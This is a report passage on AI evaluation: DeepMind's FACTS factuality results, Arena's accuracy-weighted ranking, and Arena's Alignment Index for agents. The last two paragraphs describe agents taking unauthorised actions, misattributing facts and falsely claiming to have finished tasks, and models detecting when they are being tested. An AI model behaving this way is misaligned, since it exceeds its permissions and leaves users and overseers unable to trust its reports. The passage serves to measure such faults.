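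Developers also report factual accuracy separately. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 models on its FACTS tests, which cover answers from memory, from web searches, from supplied documents and about images. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%. It made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions and 35% fewer on those answered from memory.

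In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that its votes may not reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow. It now checks the claims in a random sample of contests and offers a ranking that combines accuracy with preference. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines a claim as factual if credible sources on the internet support it. Users have to switch on the combined ranking, and the default still depends on votes. Because the combined score is a weighted sum, a high preference score can offset factual errors. Readers who mainly need accuracy would do better with the accuracy score by itself.

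For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a pleasant final message can hide a failure. Arena launched an Alignment Index in October 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. The index covers three faults in real use: taking unauthorised actions, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

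Arena argues that these faults should be measured in ordinary use because fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested. Real tasks partly avoid this problem but make agents harder to compare, because different agents may face different requests. Users may also vote for an agent's work without ever finding out that it skipped a step, so detecting a false claim of success requires a record of the agent's actions as well as the user's opinion of the result.
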